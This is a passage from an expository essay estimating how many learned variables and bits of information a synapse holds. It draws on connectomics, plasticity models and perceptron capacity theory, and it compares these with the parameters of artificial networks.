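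To see how common such pairs are, Shapson-Coe and colleagues used their 2024 reconstruction of a cubic millimetre of human cortex, which surgeons had removed from a 45-year-old woman to reach the source of her epilepsy. The sample contained about 150 million synapses. Software traced the axons and counted how many synapses each made on each neuron it reached:

| Synapses from one axon onto one neuron | Automatic tracing | One axon checked by hand |
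|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.49% | 72% |
| 2 | 2.99% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.35% | 7% |
| 4 | 0.092% (four or more) | 2% |

In the automatic figures, connected pairs average only 1.04 synapses, so merging duplicates would reduce the count by about 4%. This average is probably too low because the software often broke one axon into several pieces, and synapses on different pieces looked as though they came from different neurons.

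The hand-checked axon reached 397 neurons, ten of which received more than four synapses each, including one that received 53. That is an average of at least 1.6 synapses per partner, or no more than about 0.63 separate connections per synapse. But this axon wasn't a typical choice. The researchers picked it because the software had already found 19 of its synapses on one neighbour. A second axon, chosen for comparison, had 251 partners and three unusually strong connections, including one with 30 synapses. The true reduction for the cortex probably lies between 4% and 40%.

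The strongest connections don't seem to arise by chance. Shapson-Coe and colleagues simulated axons that formed the same number of synapses, but on randomly selected dendrites within reach, and found that strongly connected pairs were far more common in the real tissue. Adding synapses may be one way the brain makes a connection stronger than a single synapse could.

### Short-term plasticity

So far each synapse has had a single number, its strength. Real synapses also change over fractions of a second. Spikes in quick succession can use up the neurotransmitter that is ready for release, which weakens the later responses, or leave calcium behind, which strengthens them. Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram described both effects with two quantities: x, the fraction of neurotransmitter available, and u, the fraction of it that a spike releases. Between spikes, x recovers towards 1 and u falls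 towards 0:

dx/dt = (1 − x)/τ_d

du/dt = −u/τ_f

When a spike arrives, three things happen in order:

- u rises to u + U(1 − u).
- The receiving neuron gets a response of size A u x.
- x falls to x − u x.

The model has four parameters. A is the overall strength, U sets how much neurotransmitter a spike releases after a rest, and τ_d and τ_f set how quickly the synapse recovers from depletion and facilitation. Versions that also model the shape of the electrical response have a fifth parameter. The quantities x and u return to their resting values within seconds, so they are not parameters. They are more like the activations in an artificial network, which exist only while it processes an input.

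Changing U has a different effect from changing A. In a synapse with τ_d = 800 milliseconds and facilitation so brief that u returns to near zero before each spike, if spikes arrive every 50 milliseconds and U is 0.25, the first response is 0.25A and later ones settle at 0.051A. Doubling U doubles the first response to 0.5A but raises the settled one only to 0.057A. Doubling A instead would double both. A high U therefore makes the receiving neuron especially sensitive to an input that has just started, an effect that adjusting an ordinary weight cannot produce.

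Experience seems able to change U. Markram and Tsodyks found in 1996 that pairing the spikes of two neurons in rat cortex strengthened the first response in a rapid train but left the settled responses about the same, much as in this example. There is less evidence that experience tunes the two time constants separately at each synapse, and short-term behaviour depends heavily on which types of neuron the synapse connects. Two learned variables therefore seem easier to defend than four. Those two may not be fully independent, since the same episode of learning can alter both.

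### Hidden states that protect old memories

A synapse may also need internal variables that have no immediate effect on the signal it passes. The argument for this comes from theories of memory and starts from the fact that a real synapse can't grow stronger or weaker without limit.

Fusi, Drew and Abbott (2005), in *Cascade Models of Synaptically Stored Memories*, considered N synapses that can each be only weak or strong. Events that might change a given synapse occur at a rate r, and each has a probability q of actually changing it. A new memory alters about qN synapses. After a time t, the chance that later events have left one of them alone is exp(−qrt), so the trace of the memory shrinks to qN exp(−qrt). Other memories add random fluctuations of about √N. The trace sinks below these fluctuations at

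t_max ≈ ln(q√N) / (qr)

This time is very short because of the logarithm. Fusi and colleagues assumed that both neurons fire at random twice a second and that spikes within about 50 milliseconds of each other can change the synapse. They estimated that such an event happens about once every five seconds. If every event changes the synapse, a memory spread over a million synapses lasts about 30 seconds, and one spread over a billion lasts about a minute.

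Making synapses harder to change lengthens memories but weakens them at the start. The best choice of q extends the lifetime to about √N/(2.7r), but the memory then starts only 2.7 times as strong as the fluctuations, however many synapses there are. Giving each synapse m levels of strength can lengthen memories by a factor of m², but most of that gain disappears if strengthening and weakening are even slightly out of balance. Older models avoided the problem by letting strengths grow without bound.

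The cascade model gives each synapse a hidden depth as well as a strength. A synapse at the first level always switches between weak and strong when a suitable event occurs, and the probability of switching halves with each deeper level. An event that would strengthen an already strong synapse, or weaken an already weak one, can instead push it one level deeper, where it is harder to change. When a synapse does switch, it returns to the first level. Shallow synapses pick up new memories quickly while deep ones retain old memories, and the memory trace fades roughly as t^(−3/4) instead of exponentially.

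Fusi and colleagues calculated that memories in a million synapses might then last 14 hours, and in a billion synapses almost 60 days. Those figures leave out a constant. With 15 levels and a million synapses, the formula the team fitted to its simulations gives about 70 minutes, which is still more than a hundred times longer than the simple switch allows. The lifetime grows as N^(2/3) in that formula, where N is the number of synapses, but as √N in their more general argument, and later reviews use √N. *Computational models of long term plasticity and memory* (2017) notes that a mixed population of fast and slow synapses has about the same scaling as the cascade but performs significantly worse.

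Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, improved on this with a chain of hidden variables in each synapse. They compare it to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The level in the first beaker is the synapse's strength, and learning adds or removes liquid there. The liquid slowly spreads along the row, and the later beakers can also refill the earlier ones:

C_k du_k/dt = g_(k−1,k) (u_(k−1) − u_k) + g_(k,k+1) (u_(k+1) − u_k)

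Here u_k is the level in beaker k, C_k is the beaker's size, and each g is the width of a connecting tube. With identical beakers, the trace of a memory fades as 1/√t, about as slowly as it can without synaptic strengths growing out of control. But a long memory needs a very large number of identical beakers. Benna and Fusi reduced the number by doubling the beaker size and halving the tube width at each step along the row. A row of 31 identical beakers, for example, becomes a row of five.

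The lifetime of a memory now grows almost in proportion to N, or as N/log N if the chain lengthens as N grows. For 10^14 synapses, Benna and Fusi estimate an improvement over √N of almost 10^7 times. A chain of m variables has a slowest timescale of about 2^(2m+1) memories, so the chain can stay short. If a person stored one new memory a minute, 12 variables per synapse would cover about 64 years. The variables don't all need to be precise. In one simulation, the slowest variable had only two possible values, and memory was almost unaffected.

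These results show that hidden variables would be useful, but not that real synapses contain 12 suitable ones, although synapses do contain many interacting chemical processes that work at different speeds. Both models assume random, unrelated memories and an ideal observer who can read every synaptic strength, and Benna and Fusi's model performs much worse if strengthening and weakening are out of balance. *Storing and retrieving long-term memories* (2018) acknowledges the common complaint that the cascade is too abstract, but describes an experiment on a single synapse whose results a version of the model can explain. It also mentions a more detailed model of synaptic memory with 17 parameters. Most parameters in such a model are constants that describe how synapses in general behave, so the model doesn't imply that each synapse has 17 learned variables.

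A stronger reason not to count the hidden variables as model parameters is that, in the simple chain, a neuron's response at any moment depends only on the first beaker. Adam, a common method for training neural networks, similarly keeps two running averages for every weight to help decide how far to move it. Parameter counts leave these out because the finished model doesn't need them. Copying what a brain can do today would take one number per synapse, and the whole chain would be needed only to copy how it will go on learning and forgetting. Ordinary model training also has less need for the chain's protection against forgetting, since it usually mixes old and new material instead of presenting it once in order.

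### Choosing partners

The brain can learn by changing which neurons connect as well as how strongly they connect. Stepanyants, Hof and Chklovskii (2002) write in *Geometry and Structural Plasticity of Synaptic Connectivity* that a synapse can change strength within a minute, a new spine takes tens of minutes to form, and major changes to a neuron's branches usually take days. They asked how much information the brain could store by growing and removing spines while leaving the branches in place.

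A spine can form a synapse only with an axon that passes within its reach. Stepanyants and colleagues call each such place a potential synapse, and the share of these places that hold actual synapses the filling fraction, f. They derived it from four measurements:

f = 2 / (π s L b n)

In mouse cortex, spines are about 2 micrometres long (s), each neuron has 3.5 millimetres of dendrite (L), the synaptic swellings on an axon are 4.5 micrometres apart (b), and there are 78,000 pyramidal neurons per cubic millimetre (n). These values give f = 0.26, or almost four potential synapses for each actual one.

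If a dendrite has three synapses and only three places to put them, there is one possible pattern. With ten places there are 120. For a large number of synapses N, there are N/f places, and the number of patterns corresponds to (N/f) h(f) bits, where

h(f) = −f log2(f) − (1 − f) log2(1 − f)

is the binary entropy, the average information in a yes-or-no choice whose answer is yes with probability f. Dividing by N leaves h(f)/f bits per actual synapse. At f = 0.2, h is 0.72 and each synapse carries about 3.6 bits.

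| Tissue | f | Bits per actual synapse |
|---|---|---|
| Rat hippocampus, area CA3 | 0.34 | 2.7 |
| Mouse neocortex | 0.26 | 3.2 |
| Rat hippocampus, inputs from CA3 to CA1 | 0.22 | 3.5 |
| Macaque primary visual cortex | 0.12 | 4.4 |

The macaque figure is the least certain, because the data covered only part of each neuron's dendrites. *Information storage capacity of synaptic connectivity patterns* (2002), a shorter paper by the same team, puts f at 0.18 for the rat hippocampus, which would give 3.8 bits. Even a large error in f has only a modest effect on the result, h(f)/f.

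These are upper limits because they assume that the brain can reach every pattern and that every pattern makes a difference. Moving a synapse changes little if the same axon passes both places, or if the old and new axons carry nearly the same signal. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, by Collins and Jin, draws on this work and on a later estimate by Chklovskii, Mel and Svoboda. It estimates that wiring and strength together have a raw capacity of 5 to 10 bits per synapse, then divides by ten to allow for redundancy, leaving about one bit. The tenfold allowance is a guess, but it would cancel the whole gain from wiring.

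An ordinary artificial layer instead has a weight for every possible connection and can set the unwanted ones to zero. Copying mouse cortex in that form would take 1/f, or almost four, weights for each actual synapse, most of them zeros. A network that stored only its nonzero weights would need one weight per synapse plus a record of which neurons it connects. Nowinski's 14 bytes per synapse for a wiring map are far more than the 3 or 4 bits here, because a map has to identify two neurons among billions, while a spine can connect only to one of the few axons within its reach.

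### The range

A very low estimate would count only silent synapses as learnable and treat the hand-checked human axon as typical. If a quarter of synapses can change and each connected pair has 1.6 synapses, there are about 0.16 learned variables per synapse. The estimate could be even lower if most synapses were as untrained as the random layer in the earlier example. A very high estimate might give each synapse four Tsodyks-Markram parameters, 11 hidden variables beyond its strength, and about three unused places where it could have formed instead, for a total of 18 variables.

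Neither outer limit, 0.1 or 20 learned variables per synapse, is very plausible. The low estimate leaves out all the learning that shaped mature spines before they became stable, and the high one includes variables that a finished model wouldn't need. If a fifth of synapses are fixed and duplicates are as common as on the hand-checked axon, there are 0.5 learned variables per synapse. If nearly every synapse is plastic and experience separately sets its strength, its release of neurotransmitter and its choice of partner, there are about three. A range of 0.5 to 3 therefore seems reasonable.

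## How precisely synaptic strength is set

Experience can set a synapse's strength coarsely or finely. Evidence from the visual cortex of a mouse suggests that synapses there act something like a switch with two settings, which stores at most one bit. In the rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories, there is evidence for as many as 26 strengths, or 4.7 bits.

### Two synapses with the same history

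An axon sometimes forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both receive the same incoming spikes and share nearly the same activity in the receiving neuron, so if experience sets strength precisely, they should end up equally strong. Researchers can't make a brain repeat a synapse's history, but they can compare these pairs to estimate how precisely strength is set.

In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015), Bartol, Bromer and colleagues looked for such pairs in CA1, a part of the rat hippocampus. They used electron microscope images of very thin slices, which together made up a block of 6 × 6 × 5 micrometres. The block contained 449 synapses, 287 of them on spines that lay entirely inside it.

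Such images don't show how strong a synapse is, so the team measured the volume of each spine's head. Larger heads had a larger area of contact with the axon, and the axon held more packets of neurotransmitter there. Earlier studies had linked these features to stronger responses.

The block contained ten usable pairs, and images from two other rats supplied seven more. For a pair with volumes a and b, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is

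CV = |a − b| / (a + b)

The median was 0.083, so the larger head in a typical pair was about 18% bigger than the smaller one. Small heads matched as closely as large ones. Measurement error explains little of the mismatch, since two people each measured the spines in the block twice and the median error was about 1%. Bartol and colleagues calculated that 17 randomly chosen pairs would match this well only once in 5,000 tries.

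Sharing an axon was not enough to produce a match. The block also had 127 pairs of synapses in which one axon reached two different dendrites, which in such a small volume almost always belong to different neurons. These pairs had a CV of 0.39 and were no more alike than random pairs.

Bartol and colleagues left out one unusual case, in which a single swelling on an axon contacted three spines and the middle spine was larger than the other two. They say including it would not have changed the estimate much.

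### From 17 pairs to 26 sizes

The largest head was 60 times the volume of the smallest. To count how many sizes fit into that range, Bartol and colleagues supposed that synapses with the same history have sizes that follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 8.3% of the mean. They then spaced the curves so that 69% of the spines belonging to each one would fall within its own interval, a common threshold in studies of perception. On a bell curve, 69% of cases lie within 1.015 standard deviations of the mean, so each size is larger than the one below it by a factor of

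1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015 = 1.1685

The number of such steps in a 60-fold range is

N = ln(60) / ln(1.1685) = 26.3

and log2(26.3) is 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76% gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

This precision is surprising because the release of neurotransmitter is so random. If each spike causes a release with probability p, then n spikes cause np releases on average, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). Two synapses that receive the same spikes will therefore release different amounts, and they can end up the same size only if they average over many spikes. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean and solving for n gives the number needed:

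n = (1 − p) / (p CV²)

With p = 0.1 and CV = 0.083, n is 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.00689), or about 1,306 spikes.

| Release probability | Spikes needed | Time at 1 spike per second | Time at 25 spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,306 | 21.8 minutes | 52 seconds |
| 0.2 | 581 | 9.7 minutes | 23 seconds |
| 0.5 | 145 | 2.4 minutes | 6 seconds |

These are minimum times, because the calculation ignores every other source of randomness in the synapse. Bartol and colleagues think averaging over minutes is realistic, because CaMKII, an enzyme that helps trigger lasting changes in synapses, adds up calcium signals over minutes to hours.

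### A second count of the same spines

In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), a group that included three members of the original team, analysed the block again with a different method. They used the ten pairs and all 288 complete spines (one more than in the original count). They sorted the spines by size and divided them into bins, each as wide as the median CV of the pairs. That median was 0.12, up from 0.083. Most of the increase seems to come from a different formula for the standard deviation, which gives a result √2 times as large for a pair.

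The spines filled 24 bins. If each bin had held the same number of spines, a synapse's bin would carry log2(24) = 4.59 bits. The bins were uneven, with 36 spines in the fullest, so Samavat and colleagues also calculated the entropy,

H = −Σ p_i log2(p_i)

where p_i is the share of spines in bin i. This came to 4.1 bits, as much as 17 equally common sizes would carry.

The new method depends less on extreme cases. An older study of CA1 found one spine head of 0.55 cubic micrometres, larger than any in the block. Adding it raises the new method's count from 24 sizes to 25, but raises the 2015 method's count from 26 to 39.

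The estimates still have wide margins of error because there are so few pairs. The standard errors are 0.046 on the CV of 0.12, 5.4 on the 24 sizes, and about 0.4 on both figures in bits. Two standard errors either side of 24 gives a range of about 13 to 35 sizes. The pairs' CVs also differed by more than a factor of ten. According to a later comment by the neuroscientists Roman Dvorkin and Noam Ziv, the two volumes in Bartol's 17 pairs differed on average by a factor of about two. A few badly matched pairs can raise the average that far while the median stays at 18%, so the median may overstate how precisely synapses are set.

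### Would unrelated synapses pass the test?

A larger problem is that neither method requires the sizes to be reliable. In the 2024 analysis, the bins are as wide as the median mismatch between paired synapses. Half of the pairs differ by more than that, so their two synapses must fall into different bins, even though the argument assumes they have the same strength.

The 2015 formula has a similar weakness, which becomes clear when it is applied to pairs with nothing in common. (This check is not Bartol's own.) The 127 pairs on different dendrites had a CV of 0.39. Putting that into the formula gives

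N = ln(60) / ln(1 + 2 × 0.39 × 1.015) = 7.0

or 2.8 bits, although these pairs were no more alike than random ones. A method that measured only what experience had written into the synapses should have given zero. The close match between synapses on the same dendrite therefore adds only about 1.9 bits to what unrelated synapses would score.

The same difficulty affects results from the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus. Bromer, Bartol and colleagues (2018), in *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses*, used the 2015 method there and found 6.5 sizes, or 2.7 bits. Their ten pairs had a median CV of 0.46, and so did random pairs of spines.

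In *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) applied the newer method to the dentate gyrus. They found five sizes in one set of untreated tissue and six in another, or about 2 bits in both. In the opposite half of the same brains, they had used bursts of electrical stimulation to cause long-term potentiation. There they found ten sizes (3 bits) half an hour after stimulation and eight sizes (2.7 bits) after two hours. The range of sizes had widened and the pairs matched slightly better.

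These experiments show that synapses change size quickly when stimulated, but not that an untreated synapse in the dentate gyrus stores 2 bits. Samavat and colleagues accept that a synapse stores no information if nothing controls its strength precisely, and the ten pairs give no clear sign of such control. Bromer and colleagues suggest that cells in this region fire rarely and that their spikes spread poorly back into the dendrites, so two neighbouring synapses may not share much of a history. If so, the pairs are not true repeats, and comparing the two synapses in each pair can't show how precisely their strength is set.

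### Large or small in the visual cortex

The strongest evidence for coarse synapses comes from a much larger sample. Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues reconstructed a 250 × 140 × 90 micrometre block of mouse visual cortex (*Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, 2022). They mapped 1,960 synapses among 334 pyramidal neurons of the upper cortex. In 160 cases, exactly two synapses joined the same two neurons.

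On a logarithmic scale, two overlapping bell curves fitted the sizes of all 1,960 spine heads better than one. About 77% of the synapses belonged to a small group and 23% to a large group, and the typical head in the large group had about 4.5 times the volume of the typical head in the small group. Sizes varied widely within each group, with a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of about 1.7. Dorkenwald and colleagues therefore described each synapse's size, on the logarithmic scale, as the sum of a binary part (small or large) and a continuous part.

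They then compared the two synapses in each of the 160 double connections. They estimated that both were small in 49% of cases, both were large in 33%, and one was small and the other large in 18%. The correlation between the binary parts was 0.64. To test the continuous parts, they subtracted the average size for each synapse's group from that synapse's size, and found no significant correlation between the remainders.

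If experience set the exact size of a synapse, two large synapses with a shared history should have spine heads of about the same size. In these data, knowing that one head was unusually big for a large synapse did not help predict the size of the other. The fine differences look like noise, and experience seems to determine only whether a synapse is small or large.

The choice between the two sizes carries 0.78 bits, because 77% of synapses fall in one group and 23% in the other. Two equally common sizes would carry exactly one bit. Some synapses also seem to end up in the wrong group. The two synapses in a pair disagreed in 18% of cases, as expected if each one independently had a 10% chance of error (2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%). Allowing for errors at that rate leaves about half a bit per synapse in the double connections, where large synapses are more common.

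Bartol, a reviewer of Dorkenwald and colleagues' paper, pointed out that its synapse pairs differed from his. His were always on the same branch of a dendrite and only a few micrometres apart, while the mouse pairs had a median separation of 46.5 micrometres and could be on different branches. If a synapse's exact size depends on activity in its immediate neighbourhood, two distant synapses would differ even if experience set both precisely. Dorkenwald and colleagues accept this possibility, and the study of motor learning described earlier makes it more plausible, because synapses on some dendrites strengthened when their neighbours were active. Whether a synapse is small or large seems to depend on signals that reach the whole neuron, since the binary parts agreed at least as well in distant pairs as in close ones.

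Samavat and colleagues also doubt the binary reading, arguing in their dentate gyrus paper that sizes within each group were highly correlated and that synapses in the visual cortex probably store more than one bit. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the test that found no correlation once the binary part was removed.

It is still uncertain whether the synapses really switch between two states. The evidence for two peaks was fairly weak (p = 0.04), and the peaks disappeared when the team included all the excitatory synapses these neurons receive. Dorkenwald and colleagues suspect that mixing inputs from several types of neuron hides the pattern. They describe an alternative in which learning can set any strength but tends to push synapses towards an upper or lower limit. They find a switch somewhat more plausible, because the alternative doesn't easily explain why the binary parts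 agree so well while the continuous parts don't agree at all. Another reviewer cautioned that a distribution with two peaks is still continuous, and that fitting curves to it can't reveal the mechanism behind it.

### Drift without activity

Synapses change size even when neurons aren't firing, as we would expect if fine differences in size are noise. *Long-Term Relationships between Synaptic Tenacity, Synaptic Remodeling, and Network Activity* followed synapses between rat cortical neurons in a dish and found that most changed size considerably over hours and days, while the overall spread of sizes stayed steady. Large synapses tended to shrink and small ones to grow, and blocking all spikes did not stop the changes. Rubinski and Ziv (2015), in *Remodeling and Tenacity of Inhibitory Synapses*, found similar drift in synapses that make the receiving neuron less likely to fire.

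*Relative Contributions of Specific Activity Histories and Spontaneous Processes to Size Remodeling* (Dvorkin and Ziv, 2016) measured how much of the change in a synapse's size comes from its own history of activity. The researchers attached a fluorescent label to a protein that holds receptors in place, so that larger synapses glowed more brightly, and photographed cultured neurons every 30 or 60 minutes for days. Over 48 hours, the difference between a synapse's largest and smallest size averaged 37% of its mean size. When spikes were blocked, the difference was still about 23%, but not all of that was random drift, because blocking activity also makes synapses grow in compensation.

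The researchers then compared synapses that shared an axon and a dendrite. If activity controlled everything, the two should have grown and shrunk together. The correlation between their changes was only 0.34, compared with as little as 0.06 for synapses on the same neuron that had different axons. Even perfectly matched changes would not have produced a correlation of 1, because of measurement error. Dvorkin and Ziv found the true maximum by varying the brightness of the laser, which made all the synapses appear to change together, and measured 0.78. The shares of the total change are then

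- specific activity history: (0.34 − 0.06) / 0.78 = 36%
- processes affecting the whole neuron or dendrite: 0.06 / 0.78 = 8%
- spontaneous change at each synapse: (0.78 − 0.34) / 0.78 = 56%

They round these to about 40%, 10% and 50%.

A 37% change is slightly more than two of Bartol's 17% steps, if the label's brightness changes in proportion to the volume of the spine head. A synapse could therefore move to a different one of the 26 sizes within two days, while a 4.5-fold difference between small and large synapses would probably last longer. Neurons in a dish lack many of the signals found in a living brain, but Dvorkin and Ziv cite work on mice in their home cages in which cortical synapses changed size by 44% on average.

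A memory can survive drift in a synapse's size if something more stable inside the synapse pulls the size back, as the slower internal variables do in Benna and Fusi's model. If so, averaging each synapse's size over time should strengthen the correlation between paired synapses. Dvorkin and Ziv tested this with 40 pairs, each on a shared dendrite. The correlation was 0.23 at a single moment and 0.25 when sizes were averaged over 24 hours, though a day may be too short to average out slow drift.

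They also examined 124 pairs of synapses that shared both an axon and a dendrite, in another group's electron microscope images of mouse cortex, and again found a correlation of 0.23. Bartol's pairs were of the same kind, so distance between synapses can't be the only reason that pairs match poorly in the cortex.

Neurons could still store fine differences by spreading them over several synapses, whose random changes would partly cancel out. But in the human cortex sample described earlier, an axon made on average only 1.04 to 1.6 synapses on each neuron it reached, too few for much averaging. Dvorkin and Ziv suggest that memories may instead depend on so many neurons and synapses that errors in any one of them hardly matter.

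### Whether a neuron can use the precision

Even a stable difference in size is useful only if it changes how the receiving neuron responds. Size is a good but imperfect guide to strength. In Bartol's pairs, the areas of the receptor-bearing patches matched less well than the head volumes. After strong stimulation, a spine's head can also swell two or three hours before the patch grows to match. But strength may drift as much as size does, since repeated electrical recordings from the same connections have shown large spontaneous changes within 12 hours.

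An electron microscope can measure a static spine head directly, but a synapse's strength affects a neuron only through the responses to spikes. If the release probability p is 0.1, a single spike usually releases nothing, and the number of releases per spike has a CV of √(0.9/0.1) = 3, which is 36 times Bartol's 0.083. Estimating the strength of one synapse to within 8% from these responses would take the same 1,306 spikes as before. At 0.1 spikes per second, the low end of the average rate Carlsmith uses, that would take more than three and a half hours. Bartol and colleagues agree that the information "cannot be read out with a single input spike".

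But a neuron's output rarely depends on the strength of one synapse. Suppose 1,000 equally strong synapses all receive a spike at once, and each releases neurotransmitter with probability 0.1. On average 100 release it, with a standard deviation of 9.5, so the total response varies by about 9.5%. Strengthening all 1,000 synapses by 8% raises the average response by 8%, which is nearly as large as the random variation and would be detectable after a few repetitions, whereas strengthening only one by 8% makes no noticeable difference.

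Small adjustments to synaptic strength can matter together even when none can be read individually. Bartol and colleagues compare the unreliable release of neurotransmitter with dropout, a way of training artificial networks with a random part switched off on each trial. A weight trained with dropout still counts as a full parameter, so unreliable release is not a good reason to count a synapse as less than one.

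### How many bits experience sets

The studies are easier to compare if each correlation between paired synapses is converted into bits. Suppose that sizes follow a bell curve on a suitable scale, and that whatever the two synapses share comes from their common history while the rest is noise. If r is the correlation between their sizes, each size then carries

½ log2(1 / (1 − r))

bits about that history. For CA1, r can be estimated from the two CVs, because the noise makes up about (0.083/0.39)² = 4.5% of the total variation.

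| Synapses compared | Correlation r | Bits per synapse |
|---|---|---|
| Rat hippocampus (CA1), same dendrite | about 0.95 | 2.2 |
| Mouse visual cortex, same two neurons | 0.42 | 0.4 |
| Mouse cortex, same dendrite | 0.23 | 0.2 |
| Cultured rat cortex, same dendrite | 0.23 | 0.2 |

The CA1 figure agrees well with the 1.9 bits left after comparing Bartol's pairs with unrelated ones, and the figure for the visual cortex is close to the half a bit that its binary part seems to hold. The calculation treats every difference between paired synapses as noise, so these estimates would be too low if local activity makes the two synapses learn different things. Any resemblance between them that doesn't come from learning would make the estimates too high.

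CA1 synapses may well be unusually precise, but the evidence is 17 pairs from three rats. The neocortex probably contains about half of the brain's synapses or more, so its lower figures should count for more in a whole-brain average. An average of 0.2 to 2 bits per synapse seems more likely than Bartol's 4.7. With 3 × 10^14 synapses, that comes to 7.5 to 75 terabytes rather than about 176, though the number of learned variables is the same.

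## How much a network can store per synapse and per parameter

The number of strengths a synapse can take sets an upper limit on how much information it can hold. A network may recall much less than this per synapse, because a neuron responds to the combined effect of many synapses. For example, two synapses onto the same neuron, each with 26 equally spaced strengths, could hold 4.7 bits each, or 9.4 bits in total. If they always receive spikes together, only the sum of their strengths matters, and its 51 possible values hold at most log2(51) = 5.7 bits.

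Researchers measure capacity by giving a network random items to learn and working out how many it can get right. In theory, capacity ranges from less than 0.01 to 2 bits per synapse, depending on the network and the test. Trained language models store about 0.5 to 4 bits per parameter.

### The limit for a single neuron

A perceptron is a single artificial neuron that outputs yes if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and no if it is negative. Suppose it has N adjustable weights and must learn the answers to p random input patterns, where a coin toss decides each answer. Because the answers follow no rule, each one takes one bit of memory.

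Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how many patterns such a neuron can learn. There are 2^p ways to label p patterns yes or no, and C(p, N) is the number of these labellings that some choice of weights can produce. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short derivation that treats the patterns as points in N-dimensional space, with no special alignment, and the weights as a flat boundary through the origin that separates yes from no.

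Now add one more point. If a boundary that produces the old labelling can pass through the new point, a slight tilt puts the point on either side, so the old labelling leads to two new ones. Otherwise it leads to only one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one of its N degrees of freedom, so C(p, N − 1) of the old labellings lead to two. This gives

C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

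A single point can go on either side, so C(1, N) = 2. Applying the rule repeatedly gives

C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

A perceptron with two weights can produce 2p labellings of p patterns, so it can produce all 4 labellings of two patterns, 6 of the 8 labellings of three, and 8 of the 16 labellings of four. For any number of weights N, exactly half of all labellings are possible when p = 2N. In large perceptrons, this fraction falls sharply around p = 2N. With 1,000 weights, a perceptron can learn about 99% of the labellings of 1,900 patterns, but only 1.5% of the labellings of 2,100. The limit is therefore two patterns, or 2 bits, per weight, even though each weight can take infinitely many values.

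*Neural networks* (Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023) reviews how Elizabeth Gardner reached the same limit in the late 1980s with methods from physics. She considered every possible setting of the weights. Each new pattern rules out the settings that give the wrong answer, and at two patterns per weight the volume of the remaining settings shrinks to zero. The result also applies to a network of N neurons that all connect to each other and must store patterns of N bits. Each neuron's incoming weights act as a separate perceptron, so the network can store about 2N patterns, or 2N² bits in N² weights.

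Gardner's limit assumes the best possible weights, and a simple learning rule can fall far short of it. John Hopfield's 1982 model of memory raises the weight between two neurons when a pattern puts them in the same state and lowers it when their states differ. A network of N neurons trained this way stores only about 0.14N patterns, or 0.14 bits per weight.

### What extra precision adds

If each weight can only be +1 or −1, N weights have 2^N possible settings. Each random pattern rules out half of them on average, so the average number left after p patterns is 2^(N−p), which falls below one when p exceeds N. The capacity therefore can't be more than one bit per weight. Krauth and Mézard (1989) calculated that it is 0.83 bits per weight in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*. The average overstates the capacity because, near the limit, a few sets of patterns leave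 many settings while most leave none.

Their calculation was not rigorous, and later proofs depended on numerical conditions that nobody had fully verified. *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (Shmalo, 2026) proved these conditions with computer assistance and confirmed a limit of 0.833.

A perceptron with ideal learning can recall 0.83 bits per synapse if each synapse has one bit of precision, and 2 bits if precision is unlimited. Researchers dispute whether synapses have two strengths or 26, but the difference would change this perceptron's capacity by at most a factor of 2.4.

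Real synapses are also restricted in that one that excites a neuron can't become one that inhibits it. In 2004 Nicolas Brunel and colleagues included this restriction when they applied perceptron theory to Purkinje cells in the cerebellum. They fitted the theory's predicted spread of synaptic strengths to measured ones and estimated that one cell could learn up to 40,000 associations between inputs and outputs, or 5 kilobytes. In a cell with 200,000 synapses, that is up to 0.2 bits per synapse.

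The theory also predicts that when a cell stores as much as it can, more than half of its synapses will have no effect. A silent synapse in such a cell still helps store the right answers, because raising its strength would make some of them wrong. The predicted strengths matched the measured ones well, but this does not establish that Purkinje cells store as much as they can, since other processes could produce a similar distribution of strengths.

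### Sparse memories

A network can also store pairs of patterns in which only a few neurons are active. In 1969 David Willshaw and colleagues described such a network, with synapses that are either off or on. Every synapse is off at first, and storing a pair switches on each synapse between an active input neuron and an active output neuron. To recall the output pattern, the network receives the input pattern and activates each output neuron whose synapses from all the active input neurons are on.

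Suppose there are n inputs and n outputs, with k active units in each pattern. The capacity follows in three steps:

- After M pairs, the fraction of synapses that are on is ρ = 1 − exp(−Mk²/n²), so M = −(n²/k²) ln(1 − ρ).
- An output unit that should stay off turns on by mistake with probability ρ^k. Allowing about one mistake per recall means ρ^k = 1/n, so k = −log2(n)/log2(ρ).
- In a very large network, specifying which k outputs are active takes roughly k log2(n) bits.

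Multiplying M by k log2(n) and dividing by the n² synapses gives a capacity of

ln(1 − ρ) × log2(ρ) bits per synapse

The number of bits stored per synapse is highest when half of the synapses are on, at ln 2, or about 0.69. With 1,024 inputs, 1,024 outputs and ten active units in each pattern, half of the synapses are on after the network has stored about 7,300 pairs of patterns. A network of that size stores somewhat less than 0.69 bits per synapse, because the last step of the calculation is accurate only for much larger networks.

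The network must also stop learning at the right time, because further pairs keep switching synapses on until they are all on and every memory is lost.

### Memories that overwrite each other

A brain has to keep learning. In *Shannon Information Capacity of Discrete Synapses*, Barrett and van Rossum (2008) modelled a neuron that receives a new random pattern at every step, changes its synapses immediately, and later has to tell whether it has seen a given pattern before. Each pattern contributes at most one bit of information, and its contribution shrinks as later patterns overwrite it. Barrett and van Rossum looked for the learning rule that maximised the total information over all past patterns.

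With few inputs, half of them active in each pattern, a two-state synapse stores 1/(4π ln 2) = 0.11 bits. The best rule in this case resets every synapse at every step, so the neuron remembers only the latest pattern. With many inputs, it does better to switch each synapse only occasionally, and the capacity per synapse is about

0.15 / √n

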